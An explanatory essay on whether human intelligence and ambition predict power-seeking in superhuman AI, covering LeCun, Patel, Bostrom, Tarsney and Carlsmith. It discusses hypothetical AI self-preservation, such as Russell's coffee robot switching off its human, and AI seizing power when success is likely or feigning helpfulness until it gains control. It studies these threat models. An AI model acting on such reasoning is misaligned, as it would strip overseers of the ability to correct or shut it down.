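# Human intelligence and ambition as evidence about power-seeking in superhuman AI

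## The argument from human behaviour and the objections to it

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. Some researchers expect AI systems far more capable than people to seek power over them unless developers find a way to prevent it. Nobody can yet test that prediction on such a system, so both sides of the debate look for evidence in human behaviour. The argument from human behaviour draws a reassuring conclusion from this evidence. It holds that the cleverest people seldom hold the most power and seldom appear to want it, so high intelligence alone is no reason to expect an AI to seek power.

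### LeCun, Patel and the brilliant subordinate

The best-known proponent is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who made the argument in a social media post in 2023 while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun wrote that humans would remain the "apex species" after machines became smarter than them, and that people who feared otherwise were confusing intelligence with dominance. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, his evidence was that even among humans the smartest do not dominate, and that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. LeCun added that the smartest mostly do not want to. He traced the wish to dominate to our evolution as a social species with hierarchies, as he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had done in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Politicians and business leaders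 often employ people cleverer than themselves, most of whom do not want the top job, and LeCun proposed building AI to be like those employees.

LeCun still held this view in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with Manyika. He expects AI to work like a staff of research assistants, perhaps better at science than the people directing them, and says "we will still be their boss."

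In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world. Patel accepted that he had defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that intelligence in this sense correlates with extreme power even more weakly than height does, but he gives no measurement for this.

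Patel argues that power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives him authority. Intelligence, in Patel's view, mainly benefits groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. His conclusion is narrower than LeCun's because he accepts that an AI could seek power and denies only that training AI systems to be good at tasks such as coding gives them much power.

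The computer scientists Barak and Edelman take a similar view in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argue that societies and firms do not pick their leaders for intellect, and that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. In support, they cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, in which mayors scored about 0.6 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2. (A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread in a population, and equals 15 points on most IQ scales.) But the same table can also support the opposite emphasis, because every group of leaders in it scored above average. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to about 0.85 at those with 250 or more. Ability seems to help people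 become leaders, even if most of the ablest people do other work.

### Terms

Patel's trouble with his own definition is a good reason to settle the vocabulary early.

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one's goals are. Savings are an example, because they can pay for a new roof or a long holiday even if their owner hasn't decided which. Restraint means not seeking power that one could have sought, whatever the reason. A surgeon who never runs for parliament shows restraint in this sense, even if the only reason is that surgery pays better.

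A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. For someone travelling to see a friend, the visit is the final goal and catching the train is an instrumental one.

General intelligence is the shared factor behind performance on varied mental tests, and is usually reported as IQ. Pupils who know many words also tend to do well at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes, and the factor summarises that tendency. General intelligence in this sense is much narrower than the ability to achieve one's goals.

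A confounder is a third factor that can produce an observed link between two things or hide a real one. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. Confounders matter here mostly because they can hide a real link. If clever people care less on average about holding office, comparing officeholders with everyone else will understate how much intelligence helps those who seek office.

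### Three claims that get run together

The dispute involves three claims about intelligence and power, and a writer can accept any one of them while rejecting the others:

- Intelligence brings power, so that more capable agents tend to end up with more of it.
- Intelligence brings the wish for power.
- Intelligence makes power useful as a means, because a capable agent can see how power would serve its goals and can put it to use.

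Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world concerns whether intelligence brings power, while LeCun's example of contented staff members concerns whether it brings a desire for power. The main argument for AI power-seeking relies on the usefulness of power, which neither observation addresses.

The standard statement of that argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and holds that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom thus agrees with LeCun that intelligence contains no built-in desire to dominate. His thesis of instrumental convergence is that many different final goals make the same means worth pursuing. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a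 reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own survival. Better technology and more resources usually help too, which gives it a reason to seek them. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice these reasons. Bostrom compares this to filling in tax returns, which people with very different lives do without having any drive to, because not doing it would get in the way of most other things they want.

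Strictly, instrumental convergence is only the claim that power is useful as a means. Bostrom infers from it that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges this inference, arguing that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power could help it achieve its goals. Bostrom himself notes that an agent may find the effort not worthwhile if it cannot easily acquire resources or has rivals of similar strength. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Joe Carlsmith* episode, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that in a world where power is widely distributed, an AI's choice about whether to seek more depends on how much it could gain, how likely it is to succeed and how good its alternative is. In a formal treatment, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the instrumental convergence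 thesis but doubts that it predicts much unless an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

Human evidence has the best claim to be relevant to whether agents pursue power just because it would be useful to them. Most people have goals that more power would serve, and most of them do not try to get much of it. So the usefulness of power is not enough to make agents pursue it, at least when doing so has the same drawbacks and chances of success as it has for people. It is unclear how much of people's restraint depends on those drawbacks.

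LeCun also answered the point about usefulness in a 2019 exchange, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The AI researcher Stuart Russell described a toy world in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human in that world has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though it was not designed with hatred or a survival instinct. LeCun replied that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. Zador objected that a robot that attacks people runs a considerable risk of retaliation.

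LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist* quotes him telling the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo that orangutans don't have this drive because dominance is "completely useless to them." If so, the example supports him less than he supposes, because instrumental convergence predicts the same behaviour when an animal has nothing to gain from ruling others.

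### First replies

The LessWrong post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* responds to LeCun's example of the staff member by pointing out that dictators often start out as subordinates. Stalin, for example, built his rule from a party secretaryship that at first looked like administrative work. One such career doesn't show how often subordinates turn on their leaders, and LeCun is surely right that most never do. But an argument meant to reassure people about AI has to cover the exceptions too, especially if one system runs as thousands of copies with the same dispositions.

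The post's broader objection is that LeCun assumes there will be no conflict between people and their machines. Its author calls such conflict the "Game of Dominance". Two or more agents play it whenever their goals differ, anything a player can do is allowed, and the winner is whoever comes closest to achieving its goal. A player need not want dominance, and may do best by being helpful and gaining trust until it no longer needs to. The definition is broad enough to include ordinary bargaining, so "winning" need not mean taking control. It does show why lacking a dominance instinct would not rule out seeking control. One commenter compares the case with people who poison ants in their homes without any instinct for doing so. The comparison doesn't address Zador's point about retaliation, since ants can do very little to people. Another commenter, a former chief executive of several companies,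 says he never wanted to dominate anyone and that most human striving for money and power serves other ends, such as keeping promises to shareholders or impressing the neighbours. This is one man's account of himself, but if it holds widely, evolved drives explain less of human ambition than LeCun thinks.

LeCun's remaining defence is that engineers will choose their systems' goals. He wrote that machines would take over only if someone designed them to, "whereas we will obviously design them to not do so." *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, which reproduces the exchange, responds that he dismisses the possibility that developers try to give a system safe goals and fail. Russell had made a similar point in 2019 with an example from LeCun's employer, Facebook. It had once set its platform to maximise clicks and later stopped because, in Russell's view, that was the wrong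 objective. The platform was already reaching billions of people.

The most direct reply to Patel came from a reader who asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast website whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The most powerful people are not the most intelligent, which shows that charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter, but intelligence may still matter a lot. The Swedish scores are consistent with the reader's reply, which does not refute Patel's account of authority and trust.

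Other readers doubted that an AI would need trust the way a politician does. A long reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people must pool their different abilities to do anything large, which gives power to whoever is good at directing others, but that thousands of copies of one system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought an AI might even be better placed to win trust, because it could talk to every voter individually. Someone else answered that this kind of reach grows faster than anyone's ability to check who authorised what. All of this is conjecture about future systems, but it shows that Patel's argument depends on an AI continuing to need people's consent.

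### Why people may be a poor guide

Critics of the comparison between people and AI have raised eight main objections to it:

- Human ability covers a narrow range. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, a companion page to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that nerds do not run the world and says that the authors mean by intelligence whatever separates humans from mice, charisma included.
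- Personality varies among people of equal ability, and may act as a confounder. When LeCun told Perrigo that the smartest have no wish to dominate, Perrigo answered that those with the urge are the ones who end up in power.
- Law and reputation hold people back. LeCun himself says that fear of punishment and the desire for acceptance shape what people try to do.
- People die, which limits how long anyone can plan for or keep what they win. Software can make exact copies of itself.
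- People depend on others of roughly equal ability, who can refuse to cooperate.
- Able people often have better things to do. What they would give up by entering politics is its opportunity cost, and for a scientist absorbed in a problem it may be high.
- Evolution gave people drives, both to dominate and to get along, that a trained system may lack or may pick up from human writing.
- Human staff work inside institutions that pay them, watch them and can dismiss them.

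Each objection weakens human ambition as a warning about AI about as much as it weakens human restraint as a reassurance. If the human range of ability is too narrow to extrapolate from, Stalin is as poor a guide to a far more capable machine as a contented physicist is. If personality explains restraint, it has to explain ambition too, and a system without evolved drives would lack the appetite for rank as well as the sympathy and shame that keep most people in check. Death cuts plans short, but the fear of it also gives rulers a reason to cling to office. Laws and institutions deter coups and keep most staff in their place, but they also create the presidencies and promotions that ambitious people compete for. A ruler who depends on his guards has to keep them content, but he may also purge them because he cannot trust them. Good alternatives keep a surgeon out of politics, while a dictator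 who expects prison if he steps down has a strong reason to stay.

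## Measurements of how widely human ability varies

Critics of the comparison between people and AI often say that human ability covers a narrow range. If they are right, even a perfect study of every living person would cover only a small part of the range that matters, and its findings about ambition might not hold at superhuman levels of ability. Checking whether the human range is narrow would require a measure of ability that works across different kinds of mind, and nobody has one.

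### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known statement of the narrow view is a diagram that Eliezer Yudkowsky used in lectures and explained in *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences. It places a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a horizontal line representing intelligence. The village idiot and Einstein are side by side, and the line extends far to the right of them. Yudkowsky argues that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the genetic differences between them can be little more than "engine tweaks." When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

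A reader commented on Overcoming Bias that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, which weakens the anatomical argument. If sharing these parts places the village idiot close to Einstein, it places the mouse close to him too. Yudkowsky might accept that, given how long his scale of intelligence is, but then shared parts cannot show that the step from chimp to village idiot is larger than the step from village idiot to Einstein.

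AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, defends the opposite view in *The range of human intelligence*. It argues that on most tasks people range from completely incapable to world champion, with no large gaps along the way. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, even though their bodies have nearly the same design. AI Impacts grants that training or skills other than general ability may explain much of the larger differences.

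Its second argument is that harmful mutations could make similar brains perform very differently. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so some people carry more small defects than others and their abilities differ as a result. This variation would exist whether improving on the best human brain was easy or almost impossible, so the similarity of human brains is weak evidence of how fast engineers could get from a dull machine to a brilliant one.

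Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), imagines a yard full of rocket cars of one design, some of which barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Mending one takes an afternoon, but an amateur whose home-made car is approaching two miles an hour should not expect to catch up with the fast ones soon, because that could take two centuries of design work. She adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, and that AI surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago without any sign that it was about to surpass those of living people.

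The blogger Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the two sides in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* but remained unsure. He wrote that mutations explain why people vary, but that the distance from a mouse to an average person still looks far greater than the distance from an average person to Einstein. The nearest thing he could find to an IQ for animals was the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger if we divide the scores (fivefold, against threefold from chimp to human), but the step from chimp to human is larger if we subtract them (5 points, against 2). We have no basis in how brains work for choosing either method.

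Most of this dispute concerns the part of the intelligence scale below Einstein. AI Impacts explicitly leaves aside how far intelligence could extend above people, which matters more for predictions about superhuman AI. Even if Hofstadter is right about where Einstein belongs, the scale could extend far beyond Einstein. Yudkowsky's evidence that it does is weak. His examples of what lies above people, such as a computer the size of a planet, come from science fiction, and he concedes that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His remark that a human brain must concentrate all its powers to multiply two three-digit numbers is a better reason, since it shows that the brain is poorly suited to at least some kinds of thinking.

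### Wechsler's ratios

In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, whose name is now on several widely used IQ tests, tried to measure the human range directly. He collected about ninety sets of measurements, from samples of around 200 people up to nearly 100,000. For each he compared the 2nd person in every 1,000 with the 999th and divided the larger value by the smaller, leaving out the very lowest and highest as possible freaks. The following ratios come from William Stephenson's review of *The Range of Human Capacities*, the book in which Wechsler reported them:

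| Capacity | Ratio between the extremes |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The highest and lowest scores on physiological measures mostly differ by less than a factor of two, and those on tests of skill by a factor of roughly two to three, occasionally more. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than they think. He held that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a superior person, but produces vastly more. If he was right, his small ratios are compatible with Shockley's tenfold differences in productivity, because Wechsler was measuring capacity and Shockley output.

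Stephenson accepted Wechsler's figures for the body but doubted those for the mind. He cited an intelligence test that some 400 applicants to University College London took each year, on which the scores corresponding to Wechsler's two extremes were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. A longer examination with more questions would raise the ratio further, because the quick candidates would keep scoring while the slowest would still get almost nothing right. An examiner can thus produce nearly any ratio by choosing the test. Card-sorting ability does have a twofold or threefold range, but this is no evidence that intelligence has the same range.

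### Why IQ cannot settle the dispute

IQ is not suited to measuring how widely intelligence varies, because it measures where a person stands relative to other people, not how much intelligence they have. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people, rank the scores, and convert the ranks so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

The IQ scale has no true zero, so the ratio between two scores depends on the average and standard deviation the test makers chose. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above average and a score of 70 is two below, which gives a ratio of about 1.9. If the test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 700 and 300, for a ratio of 2.3. With an average of zero, the ratio would be minus one. Wechsler's ratio for body temperature has the same problem. On the Kelvin scale, which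 starts from absolute zero, the ratio between the extremes would be below 1.01.

IQ also loses its meaning outside the population that defines it. If scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, a little over six standard deviations above the average. An IQ of 550 would be 30 standard deviations above the average, a score expected in roughly one person in 10<sup>197</sup>. No population is that large, so the score has no meaning. Actual tests have much lower maximum scores. *Exome sequencing reveals neurodevelopmental genes in simplex consanguineous Iranian families*, a genetic study that used Wechsler's scale for children, gives the scale's range as 40 to 160.

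An IQ score also doesn't show how much more able a person could become. Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a post on the psychologist Eric Turkheimer's website, criticises Wechsler for treating "capacity" as a synonym for ability. A car boot has the same capacity whether it is full or empty, but an IQ test measures only what a person can do now, which is like counting the suitcases currently in the boot.

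Giving an IQ test to a computer does not show how its general ability compares with a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests. The tests are useful for people because skill at such puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities. But that is a correlation among humans, and a machine that solves the puzzles may have few of the other abilities.

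### Carrying a trend past the data

Suppose researchers nevertheless found a link between intelligence and the wish for power among people. They would face two problems in using it to predict the behaviour of AI, and an invented example with round numbers shows both. (Psychologists' real estimates of the link come from samples with the same limits.)

In 10,000 people of all levels of ability, the link between ability and the desire for power is weak but clear, with desire for power rising by 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. The standard error, which measures how much chance could have shifted the estimate, is 0.01.

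If the researchers repeated the study with 10,000 people who all lie between two and three standard deviations above the average, ability would vary only about a quarter as much as in the general population. The true slope would still be 0.05, but the correlation would fall to little more than 0.01 and the standard error of the slope would rise to 0.04, so most such studies would report no link. Statisticians call this range restriction. It is one reason to be cautious about anecdotes from physics departments or boardrooms, where nearly everyone is able and differences in ambition come from other traits. If Yudkowsky's diagram is right, the whole human species is also a range-restricted sample.

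Extrapolation is the other problem. At three standard deviations above average ability, a level about one person in 700 reaches, the first study predicts a wish for power 0.15 standard deviations above average. At 30 standard deviations, if that figure means anything, extending the straight line gives 1.5, plus or minus 0.6 at the 95% confidence level, which looks like a usable forecast with a realistic margin of error.

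The margin holds only if the true relationship is a straight line. Suppose that it also curves upwards, adding 0.01 times the square of ability in standard deviations. The curve adds 0.09 at three standard deviations (0.01 × 9), which hardly matters. At 30 it adds 9 (0.01 × 900), six times the straight-line forecast of 1.5. With a sample of 10,000, the standard error for this term is about 0.007, so the researchers would miss the curve about seven times in ten. A downward curve of the same size would be equally hard to detect, and it would change the forecast to minus 7.5, which would mean a strong aversion to power.

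A larger sample would improve the forecast only to a limited extent. Half a million people would be enough to detect this bend, but the next term in the equation depends on the cube of ability. With a coefficient of 0.0005, that term adds about 0.01 at three standard deviations and 13.5 at 30. The further the forecast extends beyond the human range, the more it depends on terms that have almost no effect within that range.

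### When a finding carries over

A reason to think that the same causes operate in humans and AI could justify applying a human finding to AI. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalized this idea as "transportability" in *External Validity* (2014). A researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every place where the original and new populations may differ. The finding is transportable if the researcher can work out the effect in the new population from effects measured in the original one and observations of the new one.

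In the simplest case the two populations differ only in their mix of some characteristic *z*, such as age. The formula is then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The star marks the new population, and do(*x*) means that somebody sets *x* to a value instead of just observing it. The formula averages the effects of *x* within each group in the old population, weighted by each group's share of the new population.

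For example, suppose that the slope of 0.05 in the invented study is causal and is an average across two groups. The wish for power rises by 0.02 per standard deviation of ability among the five-sixths of people who expect punishment if they grab for it, and by 0.20 among the sixth who expect none. In another country where half the people expect no punishment, the slope should be 0.11. This prediction requires no new study there, provided the countries differ in nothing else that matters.

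By the same reasoning, an AI that expected no punishment would have a slope of 0.20. But the AI also differs from everyone in the study in that it can be copied, did not evolve, and may have ability far above the highest in the sample. The formula requires an effect measured among people who share these features, and no such people exist, so more data on humans cannot provide it.

Applying findings about people to AI requires a theory of why they would carry over. One candidate is Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which traces the pursuit of power to means-ends reasoning that any capable planner would share. Another is the idea that models trained on human writing pick up human motives along with the language. Different findings would carry over under each theory. Evidence about calculated ambition bears on the first, and evidence about people's ordinary temperaments bears more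 on the second.

### How AI has crossed the human range

Another way to measure the width of the human range is to time how long AI takes to progress from poor human performance to the best. In board games, this took decades. Chess programs took about forty years to go from 1300 to 2800 on the Elo rating scale, according to AI Impacts, which puts beginners at about 800 and the world champion at about 2800. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987 but did not beat the top-ranked player until 2017. Draughts programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and programs for the video game StarCraft took about twenty to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020).

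AI crossed the human range much faster in recognising objects in photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test that allows five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people, including the researchers, had a median accuracy of 81%. A program passed that level in 2012 with about 85%, and by 2015 another had reached 95.5%, slightly above the 94.9% of the best trained human on record. The crossing took three years, but few people have practised the task seriously, so the top of the human range may be higher than this record.

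These times measure engineering effort as much as human ability, and they depend on the chosen starting point. As Alexander pointed out, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, in about six months. Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from village idiot to Einstein.

AI systems have recently improved quickly at mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Five human contestants had perfect scores that year. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had earned perfect scores (AFP, *AI catches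 up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same (InternetUA, 2026, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*).

The olympiad only admits contestants under 20, so it does not test the top of the human range. Husain reports in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that in June 2026 leading models still fell short of the best mathematicians on First Proof, a set of research-level problems. Within months, AI systems had closed that gap and proved several famous open problems.

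In February 2026, however, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems still had trouble with much that ordinary people do easily, such as reliably making sense of everyday scenes and handling objects deftly. They added that chatbots far exceed people at some tasks but struggle with others as basic as counting. The claim about chatbots covers models as old as Llama 2, from 2023, so it may be out of date.

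Any estimate of how quickly AI passes through the range of human ability now has to specify which ability. In olympiad mathematics, AI went from gold-medal standard to a perfect score in one year, but it still struggles with manual tasks that ordinary adults find easy.

### Whether "superhuman" names one point on a line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill in some areas with poor performance in others and, within a single area, sometimes makes errors that few people would make. On their account, an agent is more generally intelligent if it can reach a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Since there are countless goals and environments, a single score requires somebody to decide how much each one counts, and equally sensible weights might give the same system very different scores.

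In his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander judged that self-driving cars already had better reflexes than people and were better at not getting lost, but coped worse with ice on the road or animals running out. Whether such a car drives better than a person depends on how much weight we give to icy roads. If a single number can't describe how people and machines compare at driving, it is unlikely to describe how they compare in intelligence as a whole.

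The argument doesn't apply when one system is better than another at everything, because every way of weighting their abilities then gives the same ranking. Bostrom defines superintelligence in nearly this way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will reach that level while its architecture differs so much from ours, and they expect people to keep some advantages. Even if they are wrong, a system could become dangerous long before it was better than people at everything, and one could infer little from the word "superhuman" about which abilities it had by then.

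Those abilities matter a great deal to whether seeking power would be worthwhile. Taking control from people who resist would probably require persuasion, judgement of character and plans that survive months of setbacks, and a perfect score at the olympiad is poor evidence of any of them. The surprising errors that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe would also make taking control harder. A system could instead be mediocre at mathematics and very good at winning trust. Human studies that reduce ability to a single factor cannot distinguish these cases. That simplification works for people because their abilities tend to rise and fall together.

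## Formal models of when seeking power pays

Most people never try to rule others. Their restraint is evidence against instrumental convergence if the thesis implies that people should seize power whenever they see a use for it. But the thesis may instead imply that people in their position should mostly not seek power, in which case LeCun and Bostrom would both expect this restraint. Philosophers and computer scientists have built models precise enough to help decide between these readings.

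### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney models an agent that chooses a path through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. A strategy is a plan for every choice the agent might face. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls the list of these probabilities a lottery. For example, a student deciding between medicine and music faces two branches, and each leaves her a different set of lotteries over the lives she might lead.

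A utility function assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1 according to how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Tarsney's agent always takes the branch that contains the lottery with the highest expected utility. Tarsney admits this is a substantive assumption, and he doubts the usual argument for it, that optimisation would eliminate any system that behaved otherwise.

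Nobody knows what final goals a future AI will have, so Tarsney draws the utility function at random, under three conditions. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the values of two outcomes never changes a utility function's probability. It must also give some chance to every region of possible utility functions, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Power then counts as a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the branch that offers more of it.

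On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can reach a larger set of lotteries. He makes "larger" precise in four ways and proves what a random agent would do in each case:

| The more powerful branch | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| offers every lottery the other branch does, and more | More than half the time |
| extends the other branch's range in every direction | Practically always |
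| offers every lottery the other branch does, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
| extends the other branch's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

Survival roughly fits the top row. A dead agent can reach only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. A living agent can usually reach the same lottery by doing nothing, and can reach others too. Money comes closer to extending an agent's range in every direction, because it improves the chances of almost any project. An agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain that kind of power.

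Relabelling lets us compare power over different things. Someone who can choose between Paris and Rome has more power, in this sense, than someone who must go to Oslo, even though the first person can't go to Oslo. If these are the only three outcomes, an agent with random preferences that must choose between the two branches will take the one with two cities two times in three.

Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit the top two rows, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. The student who chooses medicine, for example, gains some options and loses others.

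### Why power cannot rank every option

Tarsney proves that no single scale of power can rank every pair of options so that random agents tend to choose the higher-ranked one. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and the arithmetic is easy with four.

Suppose one branch lets the agent veto one of four outcomes, leaving the other three with a probability of one-third each. The other branch lets it promote one outcome to a probability of one-half, leaving the other three with one-sixth each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers the veto, which guarantees an outcome worth 1, because the promotion has an expected utility of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It prefers the promotion, because its expected utility is 1/2 with the promotion and 1/3 with the veto.

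Tarsney's three conditions allow random draws that nearly always produce agents that are easy to please, as well as draws that nearly always produce agents that are hard to please. A scale would mispredict the choice of one of these populations, whichever branch it ranked higher. We would need to know something about the agents' goals to predict their choice.

Many human careers involve a similar trade-off. A tenured post protects its holder from poverty and disgrace, while a run for high office raises the chance of one rare prize. Each gives some control over the future that the other does not. If most people are easy to please, most will choose the tenured post, and we can infer little from their choice about whether they find power useful.

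### Absolute power and the human world

The problem of ranking does not arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent that maximises expected utility could prefer another position to it. Tarsney doubts that anyone could have absolute power in practice. But nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility.

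The chance of success can determine whether seeking power pays. Suppose absolute power is an agent's best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt to gain it brings the worst, worth 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is then worth *p*, so the agent should try only if *p* exceeds the value of the life it would otherwise have. Someone with a comfortable life worth 0.7 and a one-in-a-million chance of ruling the world should not try, but an AI system with the same utility function and a 99% chance should.

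Tarsney similarly argues that if future AI agents live in a world "much like the present-day human world", even the strongest cannot hope for anything like absolute power. Pursuing power in such a world is risky and means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. He concludes that instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting how agents behave.

The thesis doesn't firmly predict how most people will behave, so their restraint can't refute it and ordinary ambition can't do much to confirm it. People who have had a realistic chance of unchecked rule provide a better test, though they are few and unusual. Tarsney's contrast concerns an agent's position rather than what it is made of, so an AI surrounded by rivals of similar strength would be about as hard to predict as a person.

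An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Rivalry begins when people want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open when an agent seeking power would also try to take it from others.

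### Carlsmith's account of incentives

Carlsmith asks what would make seizing power the rational choice for an AI, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks that appeals to instrumental convergence, including some of his own, have been too vague about this. The AI must be able to plan, and it must care about the consequences of its actions far enough ahead to gain power and use it. Even then, seizing power has to be better overall than the best alternative, which depends on five things:

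- the chance of success
- ambition, or how much the agent values what success would bring
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing
- satisfaction, or how good its best alternative is

Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. Success would bring her about $10 million, but she would have to flee abroad and live under a new identity. He puts her chance of getting away with it at 50% and assigns no values to the outcomes. We can invent some. Let success be worth 10, failure minus 20 and staying honest 0, and let the lying and stealing carry a moral cost of 3 whether or not she succeeds. The value of attempting the theft is

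*p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × (−20) − 3

where *p* is her chance of success. At 50% this comes to 5 − 10 − 3, or minus 8, so she stays honest. At 99% it comes to 9.9 − 0.2 − 3, or 6.7, so she steals. Her motives have not changed. She switches once her chance of success passes about 77%.

Varying her motives shows how little her honesty at 50% reveals about them:

| Employee | Moral cost | Value of staying honest | Value of theft at 50% | Value of theft at 99% | At 99% she |
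|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original employee | 3 | 0 | −8 | 6.7 | steals |
| One with no scruples | 0 | 0 | −5 | 9.7 | steals |
| One with strong scruples | 12 | 0 | −17 | −2.3 | stays honest |
| One who loves her job | 3 | 8 | −8 | 6.7 | stays honest |

At 50%, all four employees stay honest, even the one with no scruples. An employer who had watched them for years under those conditions could not tell which of them to trust with an unguarded safe. The employee who loves her job could be trusted with it only as long as she still loved the job.

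Carlsmith argues that much of the classic literature on AI risk concerns something like the 99% case, in which a superintelligent system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system hardly needs to worry about failure. Its inhibitions also matter less, because it can look for a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. In the example, a way of taking the money with a moral penalty of 1 would raise the value of theft to 8.7. The system then only has to prefer taking over to its best alternative, and even a weak preference for power would be enough.

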